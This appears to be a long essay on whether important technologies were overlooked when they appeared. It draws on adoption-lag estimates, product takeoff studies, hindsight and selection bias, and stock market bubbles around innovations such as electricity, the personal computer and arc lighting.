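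A long adoption lag doesn't show that a technology was overlooked, and may not involve any neglect. As with the slow electrification of American factories, a lag includes every reason for delay, and neglect is only one of them. Lags are still useful because people can't neglect a technology for longer than they take to adopt it, so a short lag rules out long neglect.

### How economists estimate a lag

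No register lists the year each country first used each technology, so economists infer it from how use grew afterward. Comin and Hobijn (2008) set out the method in full in an earlier version of the paper, which reports an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. They start from yearly figures such as the tonnage of steamships or the electricity a country generates. They assume that, after an adjustment for income, use follows the same curve in every country, rising steeply at first and then more and more slowly. A country that starts later has the same curve, shifted to the right.

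Leaving out the income terms, the curve is

log(use) = a + g·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

Here t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so v + D is the year in which the country started. The number a sets the height of the curve, g is a steady trend, and c governs the burst of growth that follows adoption. The growth rate in year t is then

g + c ÷ (t − v − D)

The telephone dates from 1876, so a country with a lag of 4 years started in 1880. In 1930, 50 years later, the burst added only c ÷ 50 to its growth. A country with a lag of 44 years started in 1920, so in 1930 the burst still added c ÷ 10. Comin and Hobijn work backward from how fast growth is tailing off to infer when a country started. They estimate g and c from American data, which they trust most, and apply the same values everywhere else, so only a and D vary from country to country.

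Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, also interpret the height of the curve. After some corrections, it measures intensity of use, which is how much of a technology a country uses, given its income, once the technology has arrived. Late adoption shifts the curve to the right, while low use shifts it down. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, they found an average lag of 42 years. The average intensity of use in non-Western countries was about 47 percent of the Western level.

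Estimated adoption lags come from fitted curves, so they show only roughly when a country adopted a technology. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology that Comin and Hobijn tried, 394 gave implausible results, in which a country adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. They dropped these, but some of the estimates that were kept are odd too. Among Comin and Mestieri's estimates for passenger aviation, a tenth of the countries have lags of two years or less. That would put their first scheduled passenger flights in 1905 or earlier, but the first scheduled airline to use airplanes began flying in 1914.

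Steamships in Japan are another example of a long lag for a technology that was not overlooked. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Japan adopted them in 1901, 113 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788, which they use as the starting date. But the Japanese government knew about steamships by 1853, when Commodore Perry brought American steam warships into Edo Bay, and it was buying its own within a few years. The estimated adoption curve also fits Japan's data poorly because it cannot account for the destruction of the merchant fleet in the Second World War.

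### How long the lags are

The spread in adoption lags between countries is as striking as the average lag. The table gives Comin and Mestieri's estimates for nine technologies, in years after the starting date.

| Technology | Starting date | A tenth of countries had a lag no longer than | Half | Nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 21 | 107 | 180 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | −1 | 45 | 91 |
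| Telephone | 1876 | 4 | 52 | 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 16 | 49 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 6 | 33 | 65 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 2 | 24 | 52 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Internet | 1983 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The United States and Britain adopted most technologies much earlier than the average country, but the American lag for steamships was still 25 years. Early in that period, in 1790, John Fitch ran a passenger steamboat on the Delaware River and lost money on it.

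*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended the data to mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars. It found an average adoption lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries, close to the averages in the two earlier studies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three studies use much the same method and historical data. In the WIPO study, average lags for individual technologies range from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 years for steam and motor ships.

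All three studies find that adoption lags have shortened. Comin and Hobijn calculate that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology appeared. Lags fell more steeply in poorer countries. Comin and Mestieri estimate by regression that a technology from 1820 typically reached Western countries after about 37 years and other countries after about 79, compared with about 11 and 14 years for a technology from 1983.

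Part of this decline is an artifact. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they include a country only if it has more than ten yearly observations. Their sample therefore excludes any country with an internet lag much longer than ten years. Steamships had existed for two centuries by 2003, so their measured lags could be much longer. But the limit matters much less for technologies from before 1900, and Comin and Hobijn find almost the same rate of decline before and after 1950, so much of the decline is probably real.

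The starting date also affects the results. Fink and colleagues start 4G in 2009, when a Norwegian operator first sold it, and they count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. They start solar power in 1954 with a laboratory device, Bell Labs' silicon cell, and electric cars in 1973 with a General Motors prototype, although Americans were buying electric cars in the 1890s. Comparing 4G's 2 years with solar power's 56 therefore exaggerates how much adoption has sped up.

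### Why a world average says little about recognition

Uruguay generated as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) uses this example to explain a usage lag, the number of years since the United States last had the same level of use. Uruguay's usage lag for electricity was 41 years. (The WIPO study's average adoption lag is also 41 years, but this is a coincidence. A usage lag depends mostly on how much of a technology people use, and an adoption lag on when they began using it.) Uruguayans in 1990 already knew that electricity was important. They used less of it because they were poorer than Americans, so they bought fewer appliances and had less industry.

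Cars are an even clearer example. In 1990, 70 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T, even though people in those countries saw cars every day.

Comin and colleagues found that a country's lag in using a technology correlates with its lag in income per person, at an average of 0.76 over the ten technologies they studied. Countries that lag in one technology also tend to lag in others, even decades later. The countries furthest behind in electricity in 1950 tended to be furthest behind in personal computers in 2002, with a correlation of 0.82. If misjudgment were the main cause of the gaps between countries, the same countries would have had to misjudge both technologies, half a century apart. Lasting poverty is a simpler explanation, though a country with bad schools may well be slow both to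 notice a technology and to pay for it.

Comin and Hobijn's model assumes that every firm already knows about every invention and what it would earn. A firm pays a fixed cost to introduce a new production method as soon as the profits are worth it. When the economy is growing steadily, the lag is proportional to ln(1 + B), where B stands for barriers to adoption, so with no barriers the lag is zero. If real firms had failed to see an invention's value, the delay would appear in the estimates as an unusually high barrier. The 45-year average lag is therefore not evidence of neglect unless other sources show that cost does not account for it.

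Solar power is a good test because its lag in the WIPO study is among the longest for any technology of the last hundred years. Bell Labs demonstrated its silicon cell in April 1954, and the *New York Times* reported it on the front page the next day. The average lag was 56 years, which means the typical country started using solar power in about 2010. For most of that time, people who followed energy knew about solar cells, but they also knew that electricity from coal was much cheaper.

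A world average can also hide neglect. If every rich country ignored an invention for twenty years, and economists dated the invention from the first successful product, the lag would not include those twenty years. Penicillin is not among the technologies in these studies, but its lag would be about 14 years shorter if measured from the first patients doctors cured in 1942 instead of from Fleming's discovery in 1928, and that would leave out the years when it was neglected.

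### From first sale to takeoff

Studies of a single country avoid most of the problem of comparing rich countries with poor ones. Marketing researchers have measured how long new products in the United States took to reach takeoff, when sales growth turns from slow to rapid.

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied 31 household durables. Because a product with very low sales can double them without taking off, their rule for identifying a takeoff requires a higher growth rate when existing sales are small. It picked out the right year for more than 90 percent of the products. The 16 products introduced after the Second World War took off after six years on average, compared with 18 years for products from before the war. When the postwar products took off, their price had fallen to 63 percent of its starting level, and only 1.7 percent of the potential market had bought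 one.

Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, list how long sales stayed slow in 30 American consumer and industrial markets, from the sewing machine (1849) to the optical disc drive (1984). By their dates, the median time from first sale to takeoff was ten years. Compact disc players took two years and electric blankets took 37. The 15 products that went on sale by 1941 took about 19 years on average, and the 15 introduced from 1946 onward took about nine. The wait has therefore fallen by roughly half or more in two different lists.

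Researchers disagree about what makes sales take off. Golder and Tellis give most weight to falling prices. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, think that sales start low because the first versions are primitive, and that new firms then enter and improve the product. In their data, firm entry explains the timing of takeoff better than price does. "Price itself is unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off," Agarwal told MIT Sloan Management Review. The 2007 study found that entry pushes prices down but that fast-falling prices discourage further entry, so a company that cuts its price too quickly may delay takeoff.

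On either account, most buyers waited because the product was expensive or not yet good, so the disagreement matters little for judging whether the technology was recognized. But Agarwal and Bayus add that buyers' perception of quality improves along with quality itself, so some buyers may have underrated a product that was already worth having.

The entry of firms is better evidence of what people thought, because firms staked money on these products when few customers wanted them. Gort and Klepper found in a 1982 study of 46 products that entry tends to rise and fall with the rate of innovation in a market. Agarwal and Bayus found that the number of firms regularly jumps before sales do. Automobile sales took 19 years to take off and averaged only 0.3 percent of their later peak over that time, yet as many as 233 companies were in the business at once. Personal computers had up to 93 makers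 before their takeoff.

The number of firms entering a market is also an imperfect measure of recognition. A founder may expect only a small business, and some important products attracted few firms early on. Turbojet engines had at most six makers before takeoff and home video recorders had six, though six may be a lot for jet engines because making them takes so much capital.

Managers were poor at judging timing. Golder and Tellis found that many managers they spoke with did not know that successful durables usually have a takeoff, and that managers' sales forecasts tended to follow a straight line. A manager with a straight-line forecast may believe in a product and still have too little factory space when sales jump by more than 400 percent, the average increase at takeoff. A product's sales lag would not reveal this mistake about timing.

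### The electric motor and the computer

Factory electrification is the best-known case of a technology whose benefits took decades to appear. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987, one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that someone in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo.

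In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, so owners built sturdy factories several stories high. When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with one motor, or with a few that each drove a group of machines, and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came once every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one machine without stopping the others.

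That meant building new factories, and a large share of manufacturers did not do so until the 1920s. Electricity from central power stations had also become much cheaper by then. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David, quoted by Comin and colleagues, estimates that about half of that acceleration came from the growth in these motors.

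Factory owners knew that electric motors worked. Those who attached a motor to an old line shaft may have missed its best use, but David's evidence suggests that expense held them back more than lack of imagination. The industries that adopted the new layout soonest, such as transport equipment and electrical machinery, were growing fast enough to need new plants anyway. This fits Rosenberg's explanation that other industries were slower because their old plants were still serviceable.

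Jack Triplett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, doubted that computers would follow the same path. He pointed out in 1999 that the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electric power ever did. Users therefore quickly adopted computers for the calculating they already did, and mechanical calculators soon disappeared, whereas steam engines had survived alongside electric motors for decades. Later uses had often not been worth paying for at earlier prices. On this view, the most valuable uses may have come first, and there was no reason to expect a large delayed payoff.

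American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, and Comin and colleagues cite studies that attribute this to information technology. That seems to support David, though the computer was already half a century old. In any case, David and Triplett were arguing about when a technology raises productivity. Both assumed that people had noticed the computer, and Solow's joke depends on that too.

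### One lag taken apart

The personal computer's adoption lag is documented well enough to separate the years when people had not noticed it from the years of improvement and the years of installation. Bayus and colleagues date its first sales to 1974, with the Mark-8 and the MCM-70. The better-known Altair 8800 was on the cover of *Popular Electronics* in January 1975, and hobbyists ordered thousands. Prices fell by about 20 percent a year, so a computer in 1982 cost roughly a sixth of what it had in 1974. Sales took off that year, almost quadrupling to more than 3 million. Computers then spread slowly through American homes. The Census Bureau found one in 8 percent of households in 1984 and in 51 percent in 2000.

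Half of American households had a personal computer 26 years after the first one went on sale. How many of those years count as neglect depends on whose attention matters. IBM did not begin work on its own personal computer until 1980.

| Part of the lag | If hobbyists and start-ups count | If IBM counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed | 1974 to 1975: 1 year | 1974 to 1980: 6 years |
| Improvement before takeoff | 1975 to 1982: 7 years | 1980 to 1982: 2 years |
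| Installation in half of homes | 1982 to 2000: 18 years | 1982 to 2000: 18 years |

Neglect accounts for between 4 and 23 percent of the total. The division is rough because improvement continued during the other two periods. Engineers were improving computers while IBM hesitated and long after 1982. Rosenberg cites surveys in which about 80 percent of industrial research and development spending went to improving existing products, so improvement rarely stops when a product begins to sell. Installation took most of the time, and moving the boundaries by a year or two would not change that.

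The 26-year lag is also longer than the 14 years that Comin and Mestieri estimate for the average country, because they estimate when each country started using the computer, while the calculation here runs until half of homes had one. Someone could cite either number as "the" lag of the personal computer.

An adoption lag, however it is measured, limits how long buyers could have overlooked a technology, but it doesn't show that they overlooked it at all. A household that bought a computer in 1984 cannot have ignored it for more than ten years, but may have wanted one since 1975 and been unable to afford it. The limit applies only to people who eventually bought the technology, and only if the lag is measured from the first public demonstration or sale. A purchase also doesn't show that the buyer saw how much the technology would matter, since plenty of early owners bought a home computer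 to play games. The length of a lag matters more for other questions, such as whether slow installation gives a society time to adjust to a new technology, including AI.

Treating slow sales as neglect would give a very high miss rate. Bayus and colleagues list 30 markets. If a product counted as recognized only when its sales took off within five years, 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, would be misses. Only compact disc players, turbojet engines, cellphones, radios and home freezers would pass. The misses would include the automobile, which had 233 manufacturers, and antibiotics, which the list dates from 1948, years after penicillin came into use.

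## How does remembering famous cases distort the estimate?

Sales records overstate neglect because people put off buying for many reasons besides failing to see a technology's importance. Collections of famous stories probably overstate it too. If Luc Soete was right that historians take most interest in the inventions that surprised people, Rosenberg could have described every case accurately and still given a badly wrong idea of how often inventions go unrecognized.

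Joel Mokyr began his reply to Rosenberg by saying that "anyone can have fun collecting technological predictions that did not materialize." He added a 1939 *New York Times* prediction that television would never seriously compete with radio because the average American family had no time to sit and watch it. Yet he also wrote, without giving a count, that people "more often than not" took momentous inventions for minor curiosities. Collections of failed predictions can't show how often this happened, because hardly anyone collects the predictions that came true.

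### Judging the past when you know the ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that made the idea famous. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence giving a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

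Students who had not read how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, compared with 57.2 percent among students who had read that the British won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several classes of students. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, whether or not it really had. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

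The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one class, students rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

Fischhoff ran two further experiments that came closer to a historian's task. In one, he told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, he told 94 students an outcome and asked them to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know it. Knowing the outcome still raised its apparent likelihood, by 9.2 points in the first experiment and 8.7 in the second.

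People misremember their real forecasts too. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then asked them weeks or months afterward to recall their predictions. The students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. This is a good reason to distrust recollections like Depew's account, published more than forty years later, of what Orton said about the telephone.

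The size of hindsight bias is in doubt. FORRT's replication entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed, including Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), which found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12. Fischhoff wrote in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings. The bias is probably real, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much to correct a historian's judgment for it.

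It is also unclear in which direction to correct the estimate. Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote in her study of Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear." Someone who knows that lasers carry telephone traffic will find it hard to believe that Bell's lawyers could not have foreseen this, and will judge them harshly, which adds misses to the count. But Fischhoff's students also credited other people with foresight they did not have. A historian who makes the same mistake may take a vague compliment from 1878 as proof that its author foresaw the telephone's future, and so overlook a real miss.

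### Correcting for the stories people retell

Selection bias is easier to work out because its direction is clearer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 technologies turned out to be important and that contemporaries overlooked 20 of them. Writers keep retelling the story of an overlooked technology with probability 0.5, but that of a recognized one with probability only 0.1.

| | Overlooked | Recognized | Total | Share overlooked |
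|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important technologies | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Those that become famous stories | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |

Readers who know only the 18 stories would conclude, like Rosenberg, that contemporaries usually missed what mattered, even though in this example contemporaries recognized four out of five technologies.

The calculation also runs backward. Let s be the share of famous stories that concern overlooked technologies, and let r be the number of times likelier an overlooked technology is to become a story than a recognized one. The true miss rate m is then

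m = s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

In the example, s is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.556, and r is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. The formula gives 0.556 ÷ (0.556 + 5 × 0.444), which is 0.20. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so if writers retold twice as many stories of both kinds, s would still be 0.556.

The answer depends heavily on r:

| If r is | and 56% of stories are misses, the true rate is | and 75% are misses | and 90% are misses |
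|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 38% | 60% | 82% |
| 5 | 20% | 38% | 64% |
| 10 | 11% | 23% | 47% |
| 20 | 6% | 13% | 31% |

If missed technologies are r times as likely to become famous stories as recognized ones, the true miss rate exceeds one half, as Rosenberg's remarks imply, only when misses make up more than r ÷ (r + 1) of the stories. That threshold is 83 percent if r is 5 and 91 percent if r is 10. Nobody seems to have measured r. Doing so would require scoring a complete list of important technologies as missed or recognized and then checking which became famous stories, but the scored list would already give the miss rate.

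The formula can't correct a collection that contains only misses, because s is 1 and the estimated miss rate is 100 percent for any r. Much of Rosenberg's evidence is of this kind, since he introduced most of his opening cases as sharing a "common theme", the inability to foresee how people would use a technology. He defends the anecdotes on the grounds that they cover many of the century's most important innovations, which would be a good defense if they covered nearly all of them.

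The formula also requires that the stories be checked. People tell all eight of the famous cases, from the airplane to fission, as tales of neglect, but checking showed that only penicillin was missed by every group of observers. The eight cases give an s of 100 percent if the stories are accepted as told, and 12.5 percent after checking. The value of r is also uncertain, because an invented memo can make a technology famous for being overlooked when it was in fact recognized.

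### Why overlooked cases alone explain little

Selecting cases by their outcome distorts explanations as well as counts. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) describes how scholars trying to explain rapid growth in some developing countries usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over labor, and the scholars concluded that this control helped growth. Geddes scored a wider sample of developing countries on a four-point scale of labor repression, from free unions to banned or completely controlled ones. Many slow-growing countries had also repressed their workers. The level of repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and growth was slightly lower on average where repression was greater.

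Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to make the same point. Even if every Triple Crown winner ate more oats than vegetables, a trainer can't tell whether the oats helped without knowing what the losers ate.

Rosenberg's explanations for misjudgment also need to be tested against technologies that were recognized early. He blames much of the misjudgment on how crude new technologies are when they first appear. Yet insulin was crude at first too, and doctors took it up within the year. The first extract injected in Toronto was so impure that the doctors stopped and purified it before trying again twelve days later. A crude first version may make neglect more likely, but measuring by how much would require comparing overlooked technologies with recognized ones.

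Researchers can legitimately choose cases by outcome if they do it carefully. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) use data on pairs of countries for each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations are pairs at war. They show that a researcher can keep every war, take a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, correct for the imbalance, and lose little accuracy while saving up to 99 percent of variable data collection costs.

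Collections of famous inventions don't meet the conditions for King and Zeng's method. The researcher must take all the cases in each category or choose among them at random, and the selection must not introduce another difference between the categories. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The patients also differ in being the sort of people who see a doctor. Overlooked inventions whose stories survive may likewise be the ones with a talkative inventor or a good company archive. The method also needs an outside figure for how common the event is to recover true probabilities. Here that figure is the miss rate itself, which nobody knows. The method could help explain why people overlooked certain technologies, but we can't use it to estimate how many they overlooked.

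### Technologies missing from every list

Selection can also hide misses. Contemporaries may have overlooked some inventions so completely that nobody developed them, and lists of important technologies leave these out because they never became important. If ten such inventions existed alongside the 100 in the hypothetical example, the miss rate would be 30 out of 110, or 27 percent. If there were 60, it would be one half.

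Nobody can count lost inventions, but penicillin might have become one if Florey and Chain had chosen a different project. The strongest reason to think that few important inventions stay lost is that different people often come up with the same idea independently, as happened with public-key cryptography.

Rediscovery creates a different error, however. If Florey and Chain had found the mold independently in 1940, historians might now date penicillin from that year and call it an example of early recognition. The first discovery would get only a brief mention, and a miss of more than ten years would be counted as a success.

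Including lost inventions matters a great deal for estimating what societies lose through inattention, but less for judging whether people notice a technology that will change the world either way.

### Drawing cases from a list

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws cases, and ideally it was compiled without regard to whether contemporaries foresaw each case's impact. Soete, who asked for such a list of major technologies, had already worked in a field that offers some candidates. He and Rosenberg had spent about fifteen years debating with the German economist Gerhard Mensch whether major innovations cluster in depressions or in recoveries, a question in research on long waves in economic activity. Goldfarb and Kirsch took their 58 innovations, from 1850 to 1970, from the same literature to study stock market bubbles.

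A list made for another purpose can still be somewhat biased. Its compilers decided long afterward which inventions were major, and a list from 1960 would probably rank nuclear power higher than a list from today. They also had to decide which inventions to compare with which. Arguments about selection bias in political science often stall because the two sides have different comparisons in mind, according to *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on qualitative research.

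Small lists leave a lot to chance. Suppose that a historian scored 58 technologies and found 12 misses, which is 21 percent. (This result is invented too.) A standard way to express the uncertainty is to ask which true rates p could plausibly have produced it:

|0.207 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 58)

The values of p that satisfy this run from about 12 to 33 percent, which is the 95 percent interval. Finding 12 misses would be unusually high if the true rate were 12 percent, since the historian should then expect about 7, and unusually low if it were 33 percent, since she should then expect 19. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take roughly 250 technologies, and probably no one could name 250 of comparable importance. For one miss in eight cases, the interval runs from 2 to 47 percent even if the eight are a random sample.

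The interval covers only random sampling error, not bias in the list, which would make the estimate wrong even with 10,000 entries. If the 58 were all the important technologies of their period, a description of that period would have no sampling error, but using the result to predict how people will receive the next technology would still involve uncertainty.

### Rules for a fair count

Political scientists who use history have run into the same difficulty. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, complained that they paid almost no attention to how they chose among historians' conflicting accounts. The sociologist John Goldthorpe had compared historical sociologists to children playing "pick-and-mix" in a sweetshop. Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *The Ulysses Principle*, propose that researchers tie themselves to the mast, as Ulysses did before he heard the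 Sirens, by accepting criteria for choosing their sources. The same idea suggests an order of work for anyone counting overlooked technologies:

1. Fix the list. Geddes advises researchers to identify the whole set of cases to which a claim applies, and then to study all of them or a random sample. Nobody should add a technology later because its story is good, or drop one because the records are dull.
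2. Fix the date of introduction by one rule for every technology. Dating some inventions from the first publication and others from the first successful product would hide years of neglect, as it can with penicillin.
3. Name the observers. Enough people comment on any invention that a researcher who picks witnesses afterward can find a believer or a doubter as needed. In early 1905, Octave Chanute and the US Army's board would have given opposite verdicts on the airplane.
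4. Set the time limit, and report the result for several limits. Everyone recognizes an important technology eventually, so a generous enough limit brings the miss rate down to zero.
5. Read the contemporary sources only after settling all this, and run the same search for every technology.

The researcher must also decide in advance how to count technologies for which there is no evidence either way. Suppose that 12 of the 58 technologies are clear misses and another 10 have no such evidence. An honest report would give all three possible miss rates: 21 percent if the 10 are counted as recognized, 38 percent if they are counted as misses, and 25 percent if they are left out.

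Definitions can bring hindsight back in. Møller's *Reading History Forward* describes scholars who defined medieval parliaments as institutions that constrained kings and then asked why kings had accepted them. They missed that popes and kings had first summoned these assemblies for their own purposes. In the same way, a historian who defines radio as broadcasting will fault Marconi for not foreseeing broadcasting, although nobody was doing it when he began. The list should describe each technology as it was when it appeared.

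In *The Problem of History Revisited*, a post on the Broadstreet blog, Møller also advises relying on recent work by professional historians, because new research keeps overturning old interpretations. The Western Union memo is an example of what can happen otherwise. Møller admits that he finds his own rules hard to follow, and suspects this is partly because his profession rewards clear findings over uncertain ones.

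Warning scorers about hindsight will not be enough, because Fischhoff's review reports that such warnings have no discernible effect. He thinks that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work better. One way to do that would be to remove the names from the original articles and letters, mix them with equally confident ones about inventions that came to nothing, and ask readers which inventions sounded important. This would also produce a count of false alarms. Digitized newspapers have made such a study practical, and Goldfarb and Kirsch doubt that they could have done their own without them. Removing the names would work less well for some inventions, since almost any reader would recognize the telephone from its description.

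## How often were important technologies overlooked in systematic samples?

Nobody seems to have run a blind count of that kind. But economists have compiled lists of major innovations for other reasons, mostly to study stock market bubbles and growth, and some of their results are relevant to whether people recognized important technologies. They did not pick entries for their value as anecdotes, so their lists should not lean toward embarrassing failures as Rosenberg's cases do. However, they measured share prices, patents and books, each of which reflects the opinions of only some people, as do the citation counts that other researchers have used to study science.

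### Why some inventions set off booms

A boom in the shares of companies with a new technology is a public, dated sign that investors are acting as if it will matter. Goldfarb and Kirsch studied why some of 58 innovations set off bubbles and others didn't. For each one, they read histories and newspapers from the period to learn how entrepreneurs, investors and the public expected to make money from it. Where no record of share prices existed, they sometimes built one. Their index of Bell's telephone company, compiled from old Boston newspapers, was $145 a share in October 1881, $296 in March 1883 and $150 by the summer of 1884.

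They call any large rise in prices followed by a sharp fall a boom and bust episode, and reserve "bubble" for episodes in which investors were fooled. The distinction matters little here, because even investors who were fooled into buying RCA shares at their 1929 peak had noticed radio.

The innovations that Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss include antibiotics and the jet engine, but also the automatic watch, nylon hosiery and the Wankel rotary engine. "Major" here means economically significant, and most of the entries did not change society the way electricity did. The dates also differ between sources. The book covers innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, while the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), a summary from the school where both authors teach, lists cases from vulcanized rubber in 1840 to the hovercraft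 in 1955. The summary's earlier dates look like years of invention. A gap of about ten years would be harmless in a study of bubbles, but it could reverse the result in a count that gives observers only five years to notice a technology's importance.

Goldfarb and Kirsch found four conditions that make a bubble more likely, though they don't claim that any is necessary. One is uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s, department stores put on radio broadcasts to attract shoppers, RCA broadcast to sell radio sets, and dozens of independent companies built stations or receivers, so investors with quite different theories could each find something to buy. By contrast, once the courts upheld Bell's telephone patents, investors had only one company to bet on.

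Investors also need a company whose fortunes depend closely on the new technology, which Goldfarb and Kirsch call a "pure play." In *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, a 2019 Maryland Today interview, Goldfarb said it was hard to invest in electric cars except through Tesla, because a share of Ford was mostly a bet on other things.

The third condition is a story that aligns investors' beliefs, often helped by a public event. After Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies went public. Human flight makes a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. Polyester and the laser had no boom, and Goldfarb and Kirsch could find no such event or plausible story for either.

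Finally, inexperienced investors have to be in the market, and they tend to buy what they understand. Plenty of people could appreciate a radio broadcast from the Metropolitan Opera in 1922, but hardly anyone outside science noticed the Nipkow disk, an 1885 scanning device that early television depended on. The number of novices who could invest has also varied a great deal. The authors track this by how many months an average worker needed to work to buy an average share. They describe the Great Depression as an investment desert, so an invention introduced in 1935 had to find investors in a market that most of the public had left.

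Whether a technology attracted speculation depended only partly on whether people understood its importance. Goldfarb and Kirsch found a boom and bust in radio and weaker ones in television and the telephone, but no speculation in insulin. Its American manufacturer, Eli Lilly, was a family company that did not sell shares to the public until the 1950s. A researcher who treated the missing boom as a sign of neglect would have wrongly counted insulin, one of the fastest successes in medicine, as overlooked. Counting the laser as overlooked would also be a mistake, because the military was paying for laser research before anyone had built one.

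The authors then held their model fixed and tested whether the four conditions could tell bubbles from non-bubbles outside the sample that had suggested them. They used 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, the personal computer, liquid crystal displays and laparoscopic surgery. The model is probabilistic, and the book discusses technologies that, by its reasoning, should have had a bubble but did not. So even where all four conditions hold, a quiet market does not prove that investors overlooked anything.

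### The same lamps in Cleveland and London

Arc lighting is a useful case because stock markets in two places reacted differently to the same technology. On April 29, 1879, the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps that people could see for miles. Newspapers covered the demonstration widely, and people began to talk of electric lighting as inevitable. Brush's company had a capital of $3 million, but the money came from wealthy Clevelanders who knew Brush or knew someone who did, and most bought shares to keep. Before 1900 Cleveland's newspapers quoted share prices for only two of the companies connected with Brush. Perhaps forty dubious lighting ventures tried to raise money from the city's small investors, but there is little evidence that they got much.

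In London, the Anglo-American Brush company sold the same system through local companies, each with its own territory. British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, Anglo-American Brush lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to the stock exchanges. The London exchange charged lower commissions than New York's and would list any company whose shares people wanted to trade. It also settled trades only once a fortnight, so a speculator could buy shares he couldn't pay for and sell them before payment was due. New York settled trades the next day and kept small companies out. People in Cleveland were at least as impressed by the lamps as Londoners were, and they kept investing in them for longer. London's bust helped the gas companies get a restrictive lighting law through Parliament,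 and the city still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it.

Judged by share prices alone, London recognized arc lighting and Cleveland overlooked it.

### Fifty-one innovations with a share price

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It tested statistically for a bubble, defined as a rapid increase in price followed by a decline, in the shares of the company that brought each innovation to market. It found bubbles for 37 of the innovations (73 percent) and none for the other 14.

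Taken at face value, that is a miss rate of 27 percent for stock market investors. If the 51 were a random sample, the interval formula used earlier for the 58 technologies would put the true miss rate between about 17 and 41 percent. Rosenberg's claim that most major inventions were not obvious to contemporaries would then be wrong, at least for investors and as a claim about importance.

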